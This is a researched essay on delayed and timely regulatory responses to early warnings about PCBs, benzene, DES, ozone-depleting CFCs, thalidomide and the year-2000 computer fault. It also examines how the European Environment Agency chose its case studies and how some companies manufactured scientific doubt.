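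Ending production did not remove the PCBs already in use. In 1987 the OECD still found no clear and consistent fall in environmental levels. A 1996 European directive set 2010 as the date for phasing out PCBs. In 1999 PCBs were found in Belgian chicken feed, probably from illegally dumped transformers. In 2001 old transformers full of PCB oil were still in service, and many of the countries using them had no facilities to destroy the oil safely. Buildings also contain PCBs. Allan Astrup Jensen's *Health risks of PCB in the indoor climate in Denmark* reports that Denmark did not adopt a plan for dealing with PCBs in old sealants until 2011.

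### Benzene: an accepted poison and a disputed dose

Benzene is a cheap, excellent solvent for rubber. It also damages the bone marrow, causing aplastic anaemia, in which the marrow stops making enough blood cells. In 1897 Santesson reported the illness among young women in Sweden who worked with benzene cement. Mehlman counts nine cases, four of them fatal within one to four months of first exposure. A French report of bleeding in a dry-cleaning worker appeared the same year.

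Use of benzene grew anyway, especially after the First World War, during which demand for explosives had led factories to produce large amounts of it. In 1926 Greenburg and colleagues surveyed 12 American plants and found that 32 per cent of the workers had abnormally few white blood cells. The air in these plants contained at least 90 parts per million (ppm) of benzene. Greenburg's team recommended removing affected workers and replacing benzene with other solvents.

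Leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, was harder to connect with benzene. *Leukemia and Benzene* explains that blood counts can fall within months of first exposure, but leukaemia may take years to develop. The first report, in 1928, described one pharmaceutical worker. Ten years later two Italian researchers counted 10 cases of leukaemia and 60 of aplastic anaemia among people who worked with benzene.

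By 1939 researchers had also linked individual poisonings to benzene levels of less than 25 ppm and of 10 ppm. Yet in 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional body, recommended a limit of 100 ppm. It lowered the limit to 50, then 35, and in 1957 to 25. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, concluded in 1948 that the only absolutely safe level was zero, but recommended 50 ppm or less. Infante says that consensus bodies usually based their limits on what employers could easily achieve, and that corporate influence may have played a part.

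Many workplaces ignored even these limits. Turkish shoemakers switched to a benzene glue in about 1961 because it was cheaper, and breathed benzene at 150 to 650 ppm. An epidemic of aplastic anaemia and leukaemia followed. Infante considers the precautionary principle irrelevant to benzene at work because the danger was already known, and he is right about these decades. Substitutes also existed, and Italy banned benzene as a workplace solvent in 1963.

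### The 1977 study and the Supreme Court

The evidence that benzene causes leukaemia still came mostly from case reports, which cannot give a rate because they do not show how many exposed people stayed healthy. Infante, Wagoner and colleagues supplied a rate in *Leukæmia in Benzene Workers* (1977). They identified 748 white men who had worked with benzene between 1940 and 1949 at two Ohio sites that made Pliofilm, a rubber-based food wrap, and counted deaths among them from 1950 to mid-1975. No other material in the process was known to cause blood disorders.

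Seven of the men had died of leukaemia. The expected number was 1.38 based on death rates among white American men of the same ages, and 1.48 based on rates among workers in a fibreglass factory, so the relative risk was about five. All seven deaths were from myeloid or monocytic leukaemia, ten times the 0.7 deaths expected from those types. The researchers could not trace a quarter of the men and counted them all as alive, so the true risk was probably higher.

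The exposure figures were weaker because records from one of the two sites were sparse. Infante and colleagues concluded that benzene levels had generally been within the limits recommended at the time. The uncertainty about exposure mattered because the legal limit was by then 10 ppm, and the dispute was about whether benzene was dangerous below that level.

In 1977 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency limit of 1 ppm for benzene. The American Petroleum Institute challenged it, arguing in essence that exposure below 10 ppm did not raise the risk of leukaemia, and an appeals court suspended the limit. OSHA issued a permanent version in 1978. The Fifth Circuit, which later threw out the asbestos ban, blocked that too, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in July 1980.

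The Court held that OSHA must first find that a workplace poses a "significant risk" that a change in practices could remove or reduce. It suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand risk of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant. It said OSHA should estimate the risk numerically if possible, though the requirement to find a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

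Before the ruling, OSHA's policy was to reduce exposure to any workplace carcinogen to the lowest feasible level, so it needed only evidence that benzene caused cancer and that industry could achieve 1 ppm. After the ruling, it also had to show that the risk at existing levels was large enough to matter, which in practice meant estimating how many cancers different doses would cause. The 1977 study could not provide these estimates because it compared exposed men with other men and did not sort the exposed men by dose. Researchers first had to work out how much benzene each man had breathed thirty or forty years earlier.

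*Benzene and leukemia* (Rinsky and colleagues, 1987) estimated workers' past exposures from old air samples where they existed and by interpolation where they did not. Leukaemia deaths in the group were 3.4 times the expected number, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.4. But *Consistencies and inconsistencies underlying the quantitative assessment of leukemia risk* (1989) pointed out that blood tests from the 1940s fitted much higher exposures. If the men had breathed more benzene than Rinsky assumed, the same deaths would imply less danger from each part per million, and perhaps no danger below some threshold. The criticism was fair, and no new measurement could settle it.

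In 1987 OSHA issued its new benzene standard, with the same 1 ppm limit it had chosen ten years before. It had meanwhile adopted one extra death per thousand workers over a 45-year career as its threshold for significant risk, and it estimated the leukaemia risk at 1 ppm to be ten per thousand. It had based the limit on feasibility rather than safety. Another analyst's estimates for the main types of leukaemia ranged from 0.02 to 5.1 per thousand, so whether the remaining risk counted as significant could depend on the method used. *The characteristics of chronic benzene poisoning in 176 Chinese occupational population cases*, a 2025 paper, gives a current American limit equivalent to about 1 ppm.

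Infante and a colleague estimated in 1988 that the ten-year delay would eventually cause 198 extra deaths from leukaemia and 77 from multiple myeloma, another blood cancer. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* (Nicholson and Landrigan, 1989) put the leukaemia deaths from exposures between 1978 and 1987 at 30 to 490. It estimated that about 10,000 workers were breathing more than 1 ppm. About 370 of them were breathing more than 10 ppm, and they needed better enforcement of the old limit more than a new one. Infante's myeloma figure is less certain than his leukaemia figure. Ge, Spoerri and colleagues (2024), in *Occupational exposure to benzene and mortality risk of lymphohaematopoietic cancers*, treat benzene as an established cause of acute myeloid leukaemia but describe earlier results for other blood cancers as mixed.

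The Court's requirement was not unreasonable in itself, because without some test of significance an agency could impose large costs to remove trivial risks. For benzene, though, OSHA spent years producing calculations to support a limit it had already chosen. It is hard to say how much of this delay the ruling caused, since the rule had already been in litigation for almost three years and the Court did not require OSHA to take seven more. This is the best-documented part of the delay, but it may also be the least deadly. Earlier generations of workers had breathed benzene at hundreds of parts per million, when no Supreme Court ruling prevented anyone from protecting them.

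### DES: a drug with no benefit

In 1938, Charles Dodds and colleagues created DES, the first synthetic oestrogen that worked when swallowed. It was cheap and unpatented, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names. A fall in oestrogen is a consequence of a failing pregnancy, but doctors in the 1940s believed it caused miscarriages, so replacing the hormone seemed logical. Olive and George Smith published extensively on the drug's success, but their trials had no control group, and many women who seem about to miscarry do not. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved DES for preventing miscarriage in 1947.

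Warnings had appeared by then. In 1938, the year diethylstilbestrol was invented, a report described cancers in mice given synthetic oestrogen, and several more animal studies followed. A 1939 experiment on rats suggested that oestrogens could disturb development. In 1945 Karnaky, one of the drug's early promoters, noticed darkened skin around the nipples of exposed newborns, a sign that the hormone was reaching them in the womb.

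In 1948 Bernard Laplan, a doctor who believed that DES worked, warned that high doses might have latent effects on the baby's reproductive system. He would not give DES to women with a family history of cancer. The eventual harm to the next generation was therefore not quite the complete surprise that the European Environment Agency's editors call it. But Laplan's warning was a conjecture from animal experiments, and it would not have persuaded many doctors to give up a treatment they thought was saving pregnancies.

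In 1953 Dieckmann and colleagues badly undermined the case for DES. They published the larger of two trials that had randomly assigned pregnant women to DES or a placebo, and found no significant difference in miscarriages or other bad outcomes. In 1978 two researchers reanalysed the published data, using methods that had been available in 1953, and found that DES had raised the risk of the outcomes it was supposed to prevent.

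The 1953 trial found that DES had no benefit, so regulators could have acted on it without knowing about any cancer. Withdrawing a drug with no benefit requires almost no evidence of harm, because patients lose nothing. The failure to act on DES is therefore harder to excuse than the early inaction on PCBs, because PCBs did at least reduce the risk of fire.

Companies did not then have to prove that an approved drug worked, and doctors were under pressure to prescribe DES. Robinson and Shettles, who had also found DES ineffective, wrote in 1952 that it took "a courageous physician" to refuse it, because magazines had so often praised it to the public. One advertisement recommended DES for every pregnancy, including those with no sign of trouble. In the Netherlands, the Queen's gynaecologist endorsed it.

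In 1970 Arthur Herbst and a colleague at Massachusetts General Hospital described a rare vaginal cancer in seven young women. The hospital had never seen it in that age group. Herbst then ran a case-control study, which compares the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. It included the seven women, an eighth patient who had since appeared, and four matched controls for each patient, 32 in all. *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, published in April 1971, reported that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken diethylstilbestrol during the pregnancy, while none of the controls' mothers had.

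Even with only eight cases, the pattern was very unlikely to be chance. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the one exposed woman in a group of five would be the patient only a fifth of the time. The chance of this happening in all seven groups with an exposed woman is about one in 78,000. A second study confirmed the link within months, and in November 1971 the FDA declared that pregnant women must not take DES.

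Luck played a large part in the discovery. The Smiths had run their early experiments at the same hospital, so exposed daughters were unusually common there. Ibarreta and Swan point out that if seven different hospitals had each seen one patient, the link might have gone unnoticed. The cancer affected fewer than one in a thousand exposed daughters. Malformations of the womb and cervix were far more common and raised the daughters' own risk of miscarriage and premature birth, but only a special examination could identify many of them. Without the cancer, doctors would probably never have traced the malformations to DES.

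The US National Institutes of Health estimated that 4.8 million pregnant American women took diethylstilbestrol (DES). Some took it before the 1953 trial, so acting on the results would not have spared them all. Other governments were slower than the FDA. The Dutch health ministry advised against DES in pregnancy in 1974, France added a warning to the label in 1977, and there are reports of use in Spain as late as 1983.

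### The length of the three lags

The table measures each lag to the main American action, because national dates differ.

| Chemical | First warning | Decisive evidence | Effective action | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | 1937: liver damage in workers and rats | 1968–69: Yusho poisoning, and PCBs throughout Baltic wildlife | 1979: production ends | 42 years |
| Benzene | 1897: marrow disease in Swedish workers | 1977: cohort study finds excess leukaemia | 1987: 1 ppm limit | 90 years |
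| DES | 1938: cancer in mice | 1953: trial finds no benefit; 1971: cancer in daughters | 1971: FDA rules out use in pregnancy | 33 years |

Other starting dates are easy to defend and give different lags. Koppe and Keys begin their chronology of PCBs in 1899, which makes the lag 80 years, but the chloracne of that year affected chlorine workers, thirty years before mass production of PCBs began. Counting from Jensen's discovery of PCBs in eagles, the lag is 13 years. For benzene, the lag is 125 years from a death by inhalation that Mehlman traces to *The Lancet* in 1862, 59 years from the first report of leukaemia, and ten years from the cohort study. For DES, it is 18 years from the Dieckmann trial and seven months from Herbst's study. Using Italy's ban as the end date would shorten the benzene lag by 24 years.

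The fairest way to measure delay is probably from the first credible evidence of the harm that led to action. This works for PCBs (1966) and for leukaemia from benzene (1928). For DES, however, it makes the FDA's response look almost prompt, because it leaves out the 18 years in which the drug's ineffectiveness was reason enough to withdraw it.

Effective action came about ten years after the decisive evidence of harm for both PCBs and benzene, but only seven months after it for DES. The FDA could act on DES by ruling out one use of the drug, which by then had no benefit to defend. Ending PCB production required an act of Congress, and litigation delayed the benzene limit.

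## Which warnings were acted on in time?

Governments have responded to some warnings much faster than they did to those about asbestos or benzene. The best-known examples are the warnings about chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the sedative thalidomide in the United States, and the year-2000 computer date fault. All three are qualified successes. Governments acted on ozone partly before the damage and partly after it. The official who delayed thalidomide's approval did not yet know that it harmed unborn children, and analysts still dispute how much of the year-2000 repair work was necessary.

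### How spray cans could damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 in refrigerators, and later in spray cans, foams and solvents. They do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so they were safer than earlier refrigerants such as ammonia. The European Environment Agency regards the decades before 1974 as a time of real ignorance, when nobody had considered the possibility of an ozone hole.

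In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, asked what eventually happened to all these CFCs. Their answer had four steps.

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
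4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom can then repeat the reaction and destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. CFCs survive in the air for decades, so waiting for visible damage would mean living with it for decades more.

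In 1974, nobody had yet observed any ozone loss. But chemists could measure the speed of each reaction in a laboratory and look for chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. Balloon instruments soon found it there.

### The aerosol bans and the stalled 1980s

The US government proposed a ban on most CFC spray cans in 1977 and put it into force the following year. Sweden, Canada and Norway also adopted bans. These bans were precautionary in the strict sense, because they rested only on a mechanism by which CFCs could deplete ozone. They cost little because pumps, roll-ons and other propellants could replace the CFCs, and many shoppers had already given up aerosols.

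The European Community did less, settling in 1980 for a cap on production capacity and a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) had noted that Molina and Rowland's theory rested on a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. That criticism was fair, but the simplification also meant that the model could not show what turned out to be the worst of the danger, an ozone hole over one continent.

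Progress then stopped. Forecasts of ozone loss kept changing, which made further cuts harder to justify. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of about 7 per cent. As chemists revised their reaction rates, its forecast rose to 16 per cent in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. CFCs were also harder to replace in their remaining uses, such as refrigeration and cleaning electronics. DuPont, the largest producer, shelved its search for substitutes around 1980, and world production began to rise again. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research, but they agreed on no formal action, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *Global Efforts to Recover Ozone*.

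### The hole and the treaty

Two months later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. They had been measuring ozone there for other reasons, and the European Environment Agency calls the discovery essentially serendipitous. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

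Molina and Rowland's 1974 mechanism could not explain the Antarctic ozone hole because it depends on free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere, where the ozone was disappearing. Icy clouds form in the stratosphere during the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surfaces release chlorine from the stable compounds that normally hold it. When sunlight returns in spring, pairs of chlorine monoxide molecules join and break apart, freeing chlorine to destroy ozone without the need for oxygen atoms. Molina and Rowland had therefore correctly identified chlorine as the cause, but not where the loss would occur, how fast it would happen or the full chemistry behind it. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) write in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat proved far worse than forecast.

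Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine. Some scientists had proposed that changes in winds or in the sun's activity caused it instead. The treaty required members to halve CFC production by 1999, which soon proved too little. In March 1989, ministers in Brussels accepted the need for a complete phase-out. Treaty members adopted one in 1990, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund helped them pay for the phase-out.

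### The world without the treaty

Scientists have to simulate an atmosphere in which CFC production continued, because nobody can observe one. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) assumes that production of ozone-destroying chemicals grows by 3 per cent a year. In its model, the world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, sunburning ultraviolet light in northern mid-latitude summers more than doubles.

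The weak point is the assumption of uninterrupted growth. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015) think it unlikely that governments would have done nothing until the middle of the century as the damage mounted. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, they instead estimated what the treaty had achieved by 2013. Their model used actual weather, and its run with the treaty closely matched satellite measurements of ozone. They then ran it again with 3 per cent growth in production after 1987.

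Without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40 per cent larger by 2013, and the cold winter of 2011 would have opened a hole over the Arctic. Ultraviolet levels would have been 8 to 12 per cent higher in the populated parts of Australia and New Zealand, and over 14 per cent higher in Britain. These results are more persuasive than the projected collapse in 2065 because they depend on only 26 years of assumed growth in emissions. Chipperfield and colleagues cite an earlier, very rough estimate that the treaty will have prevented about 2 million cases of skin cancer by 2030.

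Ultraviolet measurements at the ground provide a separate test of the treaty's effect. In *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, McKenzie and colleagues compared readings from 17 sites, from the Arctic to the South Pole, against simulations with and without the treaty. UV trends between 1996 and 2018 were small or indistinguishable from zero, according to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*. This fits only the simulations with the treaty.

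### Early action, or late action that worked?

*How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), from IGSD, an American environmental policy institute, calls the protection of the ozone layer a "spectacular" use of the principle. Farman's *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, written soon after the Brussels meeting, instead attributes the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

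Whether governments acted in time on the warning about CFCs depends on which action is being judged. The United States banned CFC aerosols four years after the warning, before any damage to the ozone layer had been observed. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the warning, and industrial countries ended production after 22. By then the ozone hole had opened, and the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers as a result.

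An earlier phase-out might have prevented the ozone hole. *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* models one that starts ten years before the Montreal Protocol. In this scenario, chlorine stays below the level at which Farman's team found the hole, even though countries keep using some of the chemicals permanently, and the extra cost is moderate. However, the cost would have looked higher in 1977, because officials could not have known which substitutes would work.

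On balance, action on ozone came late but still worked, after a small early start. Luck also helped. The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* points out that if industry had chosen similar compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone much faster than chlorine, much of the ozone layer could have been lost before anyone understood the chemistry.

The international assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Those dates may be too early. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found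 that actual emissions contradict this assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The full text of the next international assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

A single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes the 2026 hole to an unusually powerful ring of polar winds, and reports that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

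### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors there and in dozens of other countries gave it to pregnant women for insomnia and nausea. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

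Kelsey objected that the safety studies were too limited and that Merrell could not explain how the body absorbed the drug. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60-day period restarted. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for months. She asked Merrell for more information and, by May, for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company contacted her or her superiors about 50 times to press for approval.

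In November 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. The German maker withdrew the drug within days, and Merrell dropped its application to sell it in the United States in March 1962. Thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 of them in the United States, where Merrell had given doctors some 2.5 million tablets for supposed trials.

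Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects when she first objected, so she did not foresee the disaster. But she did not need to. Her decision was reasonable because the maker had not shown that the drug was safe, and a sedative was not urgent enough to justify guessing. The delay gave evidence from abroad time to arrive. (The same slowness can cost lives when the drug is a good one.)

The FDA did less well with DES. While Kelsey was holding up thalidomide, American doctors were still giving DES to pregnant women, years after a trial had found it ineffective. The FDA's power to block new drugs did not affect DES, which was already on the market. In 1962 Congress, alarmed by thalidomide, required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

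### The year-2000 computer fault

For decades, programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. To work out the age of a pensioner born in 1935, a program would subtract 35 from 99 in 1999 and get 64, but in 2000 it would subtract 35 from 00 and get minus 35. Programmers had warned about this since the 1970s, but most repairs began only in the mid-1990s. Nobody disputed the mechanism, and any owner could test a system by setting its clock forward, but people were unsure how many systems would fail and how badly.

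The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on the Y2K computer problem at about $100 billion, and forecasts of worldwide spending ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Sceptics, among them the Australian economist John Quiggin, pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had started late and spent far less, yet had hardly more trouble. Many small American firms had done nothing and were fine too. The sceptics thought it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. Defenders of the spending replied that the countries that spent little depended less on computers and received software that suppliers had corrected for all their customers.

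Waiting to fix a system until it fails works only if somebody notices the failure. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated women's ages after the new year and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results on their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff didn't discover the error for months. Computer repairs at hospitals, banks and power companies therefore seem easy to defend, while much of the checking of minor equipment was probably wasted. No one has a good estimate of how much money was spent on each.

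### Why success can look like a false alarm

People remember a successful precaution the same way they remember a false alarm, as a frightening forecast, a large bill and no disaster. The two differ in what would have happened without the precaution, and there are three ways to find that out.

The best evidence that acting on a warning prevented harm is a comparison group that didn't act. Thalidomide had one, since West Germany sold the drug while the United States held it back. Without the birth defects abroad, the FDA's Frances Kelsey might be remembered as an official who kept a popular sedative from American patients because of a few reports of numb fingers. The comparison for the year-2000 computer bug is much weaker because countries that did little still benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Ozone depletion has no comparison group, since everyone shares one atmosphere.

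Models can estimate what would have happened if nobody had acted on a warning, but only if they pass tests against what did happen, as the ozone models have. Nobody built a comparable model of what the Y2K bug would have done to the world's computers if it had been left unfixed.

The remaining evidence comes from near misses, where the precaution had a gap and some harm got through, as with the 17 American children and the Sheffield tests. These cases prove that the hazard was real, but not how much harm it would have done without the precaution, so they cannot justify all of a $100 billion bill.

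### What the heeded cases had in common

Commentators often credit early action to a clear mechanism of harm, available substitutes, a small number of producers or a regulator with a veto. As a check, the table also includes leaded petrol, where action came late, because a factor that causes early action should be absent from that case.

| | Ozone | Thalidomide in the US | Year-2000 fault | Leaded petrol |
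|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testable mechanism | Yes | No | Yes | Only for high doses |
| Substitutes | At once for spray cans, later for other uses | Other sedatives | Corrected software | Alcohol, at a higher price |
| Few producers | Yes | One applicant | No | Yes |
| Regulator with a veto | No | Yes | No | No |

The availability of a substitute is the only feature that all three heeded cases share, but leaded petrol had a substitute too, and the warnings about it were not acted on in time. Having few producers can help or hinder regulation. It made the CFC treaty easier to negotiate and enforce, but it let the makers of leaded petrol control the research.

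The incentives of those who had to act may have mattered more. DuPont could hope to sell the replacements for CFCs, and firms that repaired their computers were mainly protecting themselves. The Ethyl Corporation had nothing to gain from alcohol as an alternative to its lead additive. Merrell had strong reasons to resist, and did, but the law let one official make the company wait. These three successes were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often favorable incentives or a legal power to delay leads to timely action.

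## What did the European Environment Agency conclude from its cases?

Most of the histories of delay told so far come from two collections that the European Environment Agency published in 2001 and 2013. The agency informs EU policymakers about the environment and wanted the histories to be useful to them. Its editors drew twelve lessons from the first collection and used the second to argue for more precaution in general. Whether the cases can support these conclusions depends partly on how the editors selected the cases.

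### How the editors chose cases and authors

The 2001 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* contains 14 case studies. Five are the histories of asbestos, benzene, PCBs, DES and CFCs. The others cover overfishing, radiation, antibiotics and growth hormones in livestock, sulphur dioxide, the petrol additive MTBE, the ship-paint ingredient TBT, pollution of the Great Lakes, and BSE, or mad cow disease. David Gee, who started the project, was a former director of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, according to the author notes in the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions*. Poul Harremoës, a Danish environmental engineer, chaired the team of seven editors, four of whom also wrote or co-wrote a case study.

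The editors asked every author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what the costs and benefits were and who bore them, and what future decision-makers could learn.

The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* explains that the editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough for them to assess how governments had responded. They left out climate change because they thought it was still too controversial. The authors worked unpaid, and most had taken part in the events they described. Michael Gilbertson, for example, had spent most of his career studying Great Lakes pollution and pressing for a clean-up. Participants like him know the facts better than outsiders do, but they are less likely to ask whether somebody acted too soon.

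The editors looked for cases of needless precaution. They invited industry representatives to submit some, and the representatives suggested *Facts versus Fears*, a 1998 American publication with about 25 alleged examples. The editors offered to print the strongest half dozen. According to the European Environment Agency, the representatives then declined because the examples did not stand up to closer examination. The volume therefore contains only false negatives. It mentions two possible cases of needless precaution for future study, the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the year-2000 computer fault.

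The second volume came out in January 2013. IISD (2013), a Canadian policy institute, counts 20 case studies in it. The volume covers climate change, as well as hazards that scientists were still disputing, such as those of mobile phones, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology. One of its editors co-wrote a chapter on false alarms. According to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013), the editors chose topics with advice from an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini. The Collegium is an academy of environmental and occupational health that the asbestos researcher Irving Selikoff helped to found. Its members were well placed to spot neglected hazards but unlikely to propose many examples of overreaction.

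### The twelve lessons

The editors begin by distinguishing ignorance from risk and uncertainty. A regulator faces risk when it knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and uncertainty when it knows the outcomes but not the probabilities. It faces ignorance when nobody has thought of some of the outcomes, as with CFCs before 1974. Regulators can't test for a harm nobody has imagined, but the European Environment Agency argues that some properties of a chemical indicate how bad an unforeseen harm would be. Persistence was one such clue for PCBs, CFCs and MTBE. Swedish chemicals policy already used persistence and build-up in living tissue as stand-ins for unknown harms.

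The next lesson is to monitor health and the environment over the long term and to research early warnings promptly. BSE is the clearest example of failing to do so. British vets identified the disease in cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry based its early position on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually found that they did. Scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, was the favoured explanation for BSE, but experiments on whether cattle could catch it did not begin until 1996. Nobody surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food supply. Throughout this period, ministers cited the lack of evidence of harm.

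Three of the lessons concern gaps in a field's knowledge, barriers between fields, and differences between assumed and actual conditions. MTBE illustrates all three. Refiners added it to petrol as a replacement for lead, and specialists in engines, combustion and air pollution assessed it. They largely disregarded its persistence and the strong taste and smell it gave water, although these were already known. American regulators also underestimated how much petrol leaked from storage tanks at filling stations, and so how much MTBE would reach groundwater.

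The editors also want regulators to examine a product's claimed benefits as closely as its risks, and to compare it with alternatives. The cases of DES and radiation support the first request. A trial had shown that DES did not work, and people used radiation to fit children's shoes, treat ringworm and remove unwanted hair until an international committee ruled in the 1950s that every use needed a justification. The MTBE case supports the second, since officials hardly considered alternatives such as ethanol or better engines. The editors add that several competing technologies are safer than one dominant product, because an unexpected harm from any one of them will be smaller.

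Two more lessons are that officials should use the knowledge of people outside the relevant professions and take account of the public's values. Swedish farmers knew how to raise healthy animals without routine antibiotics, and limited their use before the law required it. In an even better example from the second volume, workers at a factory making the pesticide DBCP noticed in 1977 that they were failing to father children, and a government study then found that many had few sperm or none. As an example of public values, the European Environment Agency cites people's disgust on learning that farmers fed offal to cattle. If farmers had avoided the practice, the BSE epidemic would probably have been much smaller.

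Regulators should also be independent, and governments should remove institutional obstacles to learning. Britain's agriculture ministry answered first to the farming industry and then to consumers. It waited about 17 months before telling the health department about BSE. In 1988 an expert committee thought there might be a scientific case for banning all cattle brains from human food, but judged the ban politically impossible. Governments have also silenced their own experts. In the 1930s, scientists at a Californian agency lost their jobs after criticising the overfishing of sardines.

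The last lesson is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting once there are reasonable grounds for concern. Britain's Swann Committee did this in 1969 when it concluded that antibiotics in animal feed could breed resistant bacteria, recommended restrictions, and wrote that calls for more research "should not be allowed to hold up our recommendations". Later governments weakened the restrictions, and researchers did not follow up the committee's concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

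### How companies produced doubt

In the 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency blamed much of the delay on misplaced certainty that products were harmless and on a lack of political will. In 2013 it placed far more of the blame on companies, attributing most of the harm described in the historical chapters to "irresponsible corporations", some of which had deliberately produced doubt about the science.

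If regulators wait for scientific agreement before acting, a company can delay them without proving its product safe. It only has to keep scientists disagreeing, or make them appear to disagree. It can do this by funding studies that are likely to find no harm, hiring experts to criticise the studies that do find harm, and then calling for more research.

The best evidence comes from tobacco, because American lawsuits forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal documents. Lisa Bero used them in the European Environment Agency's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* to describe the industry's campaign over second-hand smoke. She writes that the industry's main motive was to generate controversy about the health risks of its products. The companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research in the late 1980s to create such doubt, according to TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science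 Case Studies*, a guide to the industry's methods. The guide also describes the Whitecoat Project, a covert plan Philip Morris drew up at about the same time, as an example of how companies hid their part in research. The internal documents matter because a published study cannot show why its sponsor funded it. A company that sincerely believes its product is harmless might also fund research that finds no harm.

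Makers of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, did something similar. Workers were developing an incurable lung disease at exposures below the legal limit. In their European Environment Agency chapter on beryllium, David Michaels and Celeste Monforton report that the industry hired public relations and "product defence" firms to dispute the evidence. When the industry could no longer credibly deny the disease, it found a new argument for delaying a stricter limit.

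Companies did not always behave this way. Makers of vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, hid evidence that it damaged workers' skin and bones, and later that it caused a rare liver cancer. But once the cancer evidence was public, the industry moved quickly, paying for further cancer tests and later complying with a large cut in permitted exposure. Trade associations often took a harder line than many of their own members.

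The documents prove that some companies produced doubt on purpose. They are much weaker evidence of how common the practice was, because they come mainly from companies that were sued. Bero notes that most industries have never had to release their files. The documents also can't show how much delay the doubt caused. And an objection that suits a company may still be correct. For example, exposure records for the Ohio benzene workers really were sparse.

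Self-deception, as well as deliberate deception, can explain what companies did. Le Menestrel and Rode, in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, reviewed the cases in both volumes and found that in virtually all of them the company expected to profit by carrying on. But they also describe psychological barriers that keep managers from recognising a conflict between profit and safety. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* calls this "ethical blindness", a tendency to read ambiguous evidence in one's own favour, often without realising it. Access to company files can expose a lie, but it will do little about managers who honestly believe that their product is safe. Those managers need to hear from researchers whose income doesn't depend on the product.

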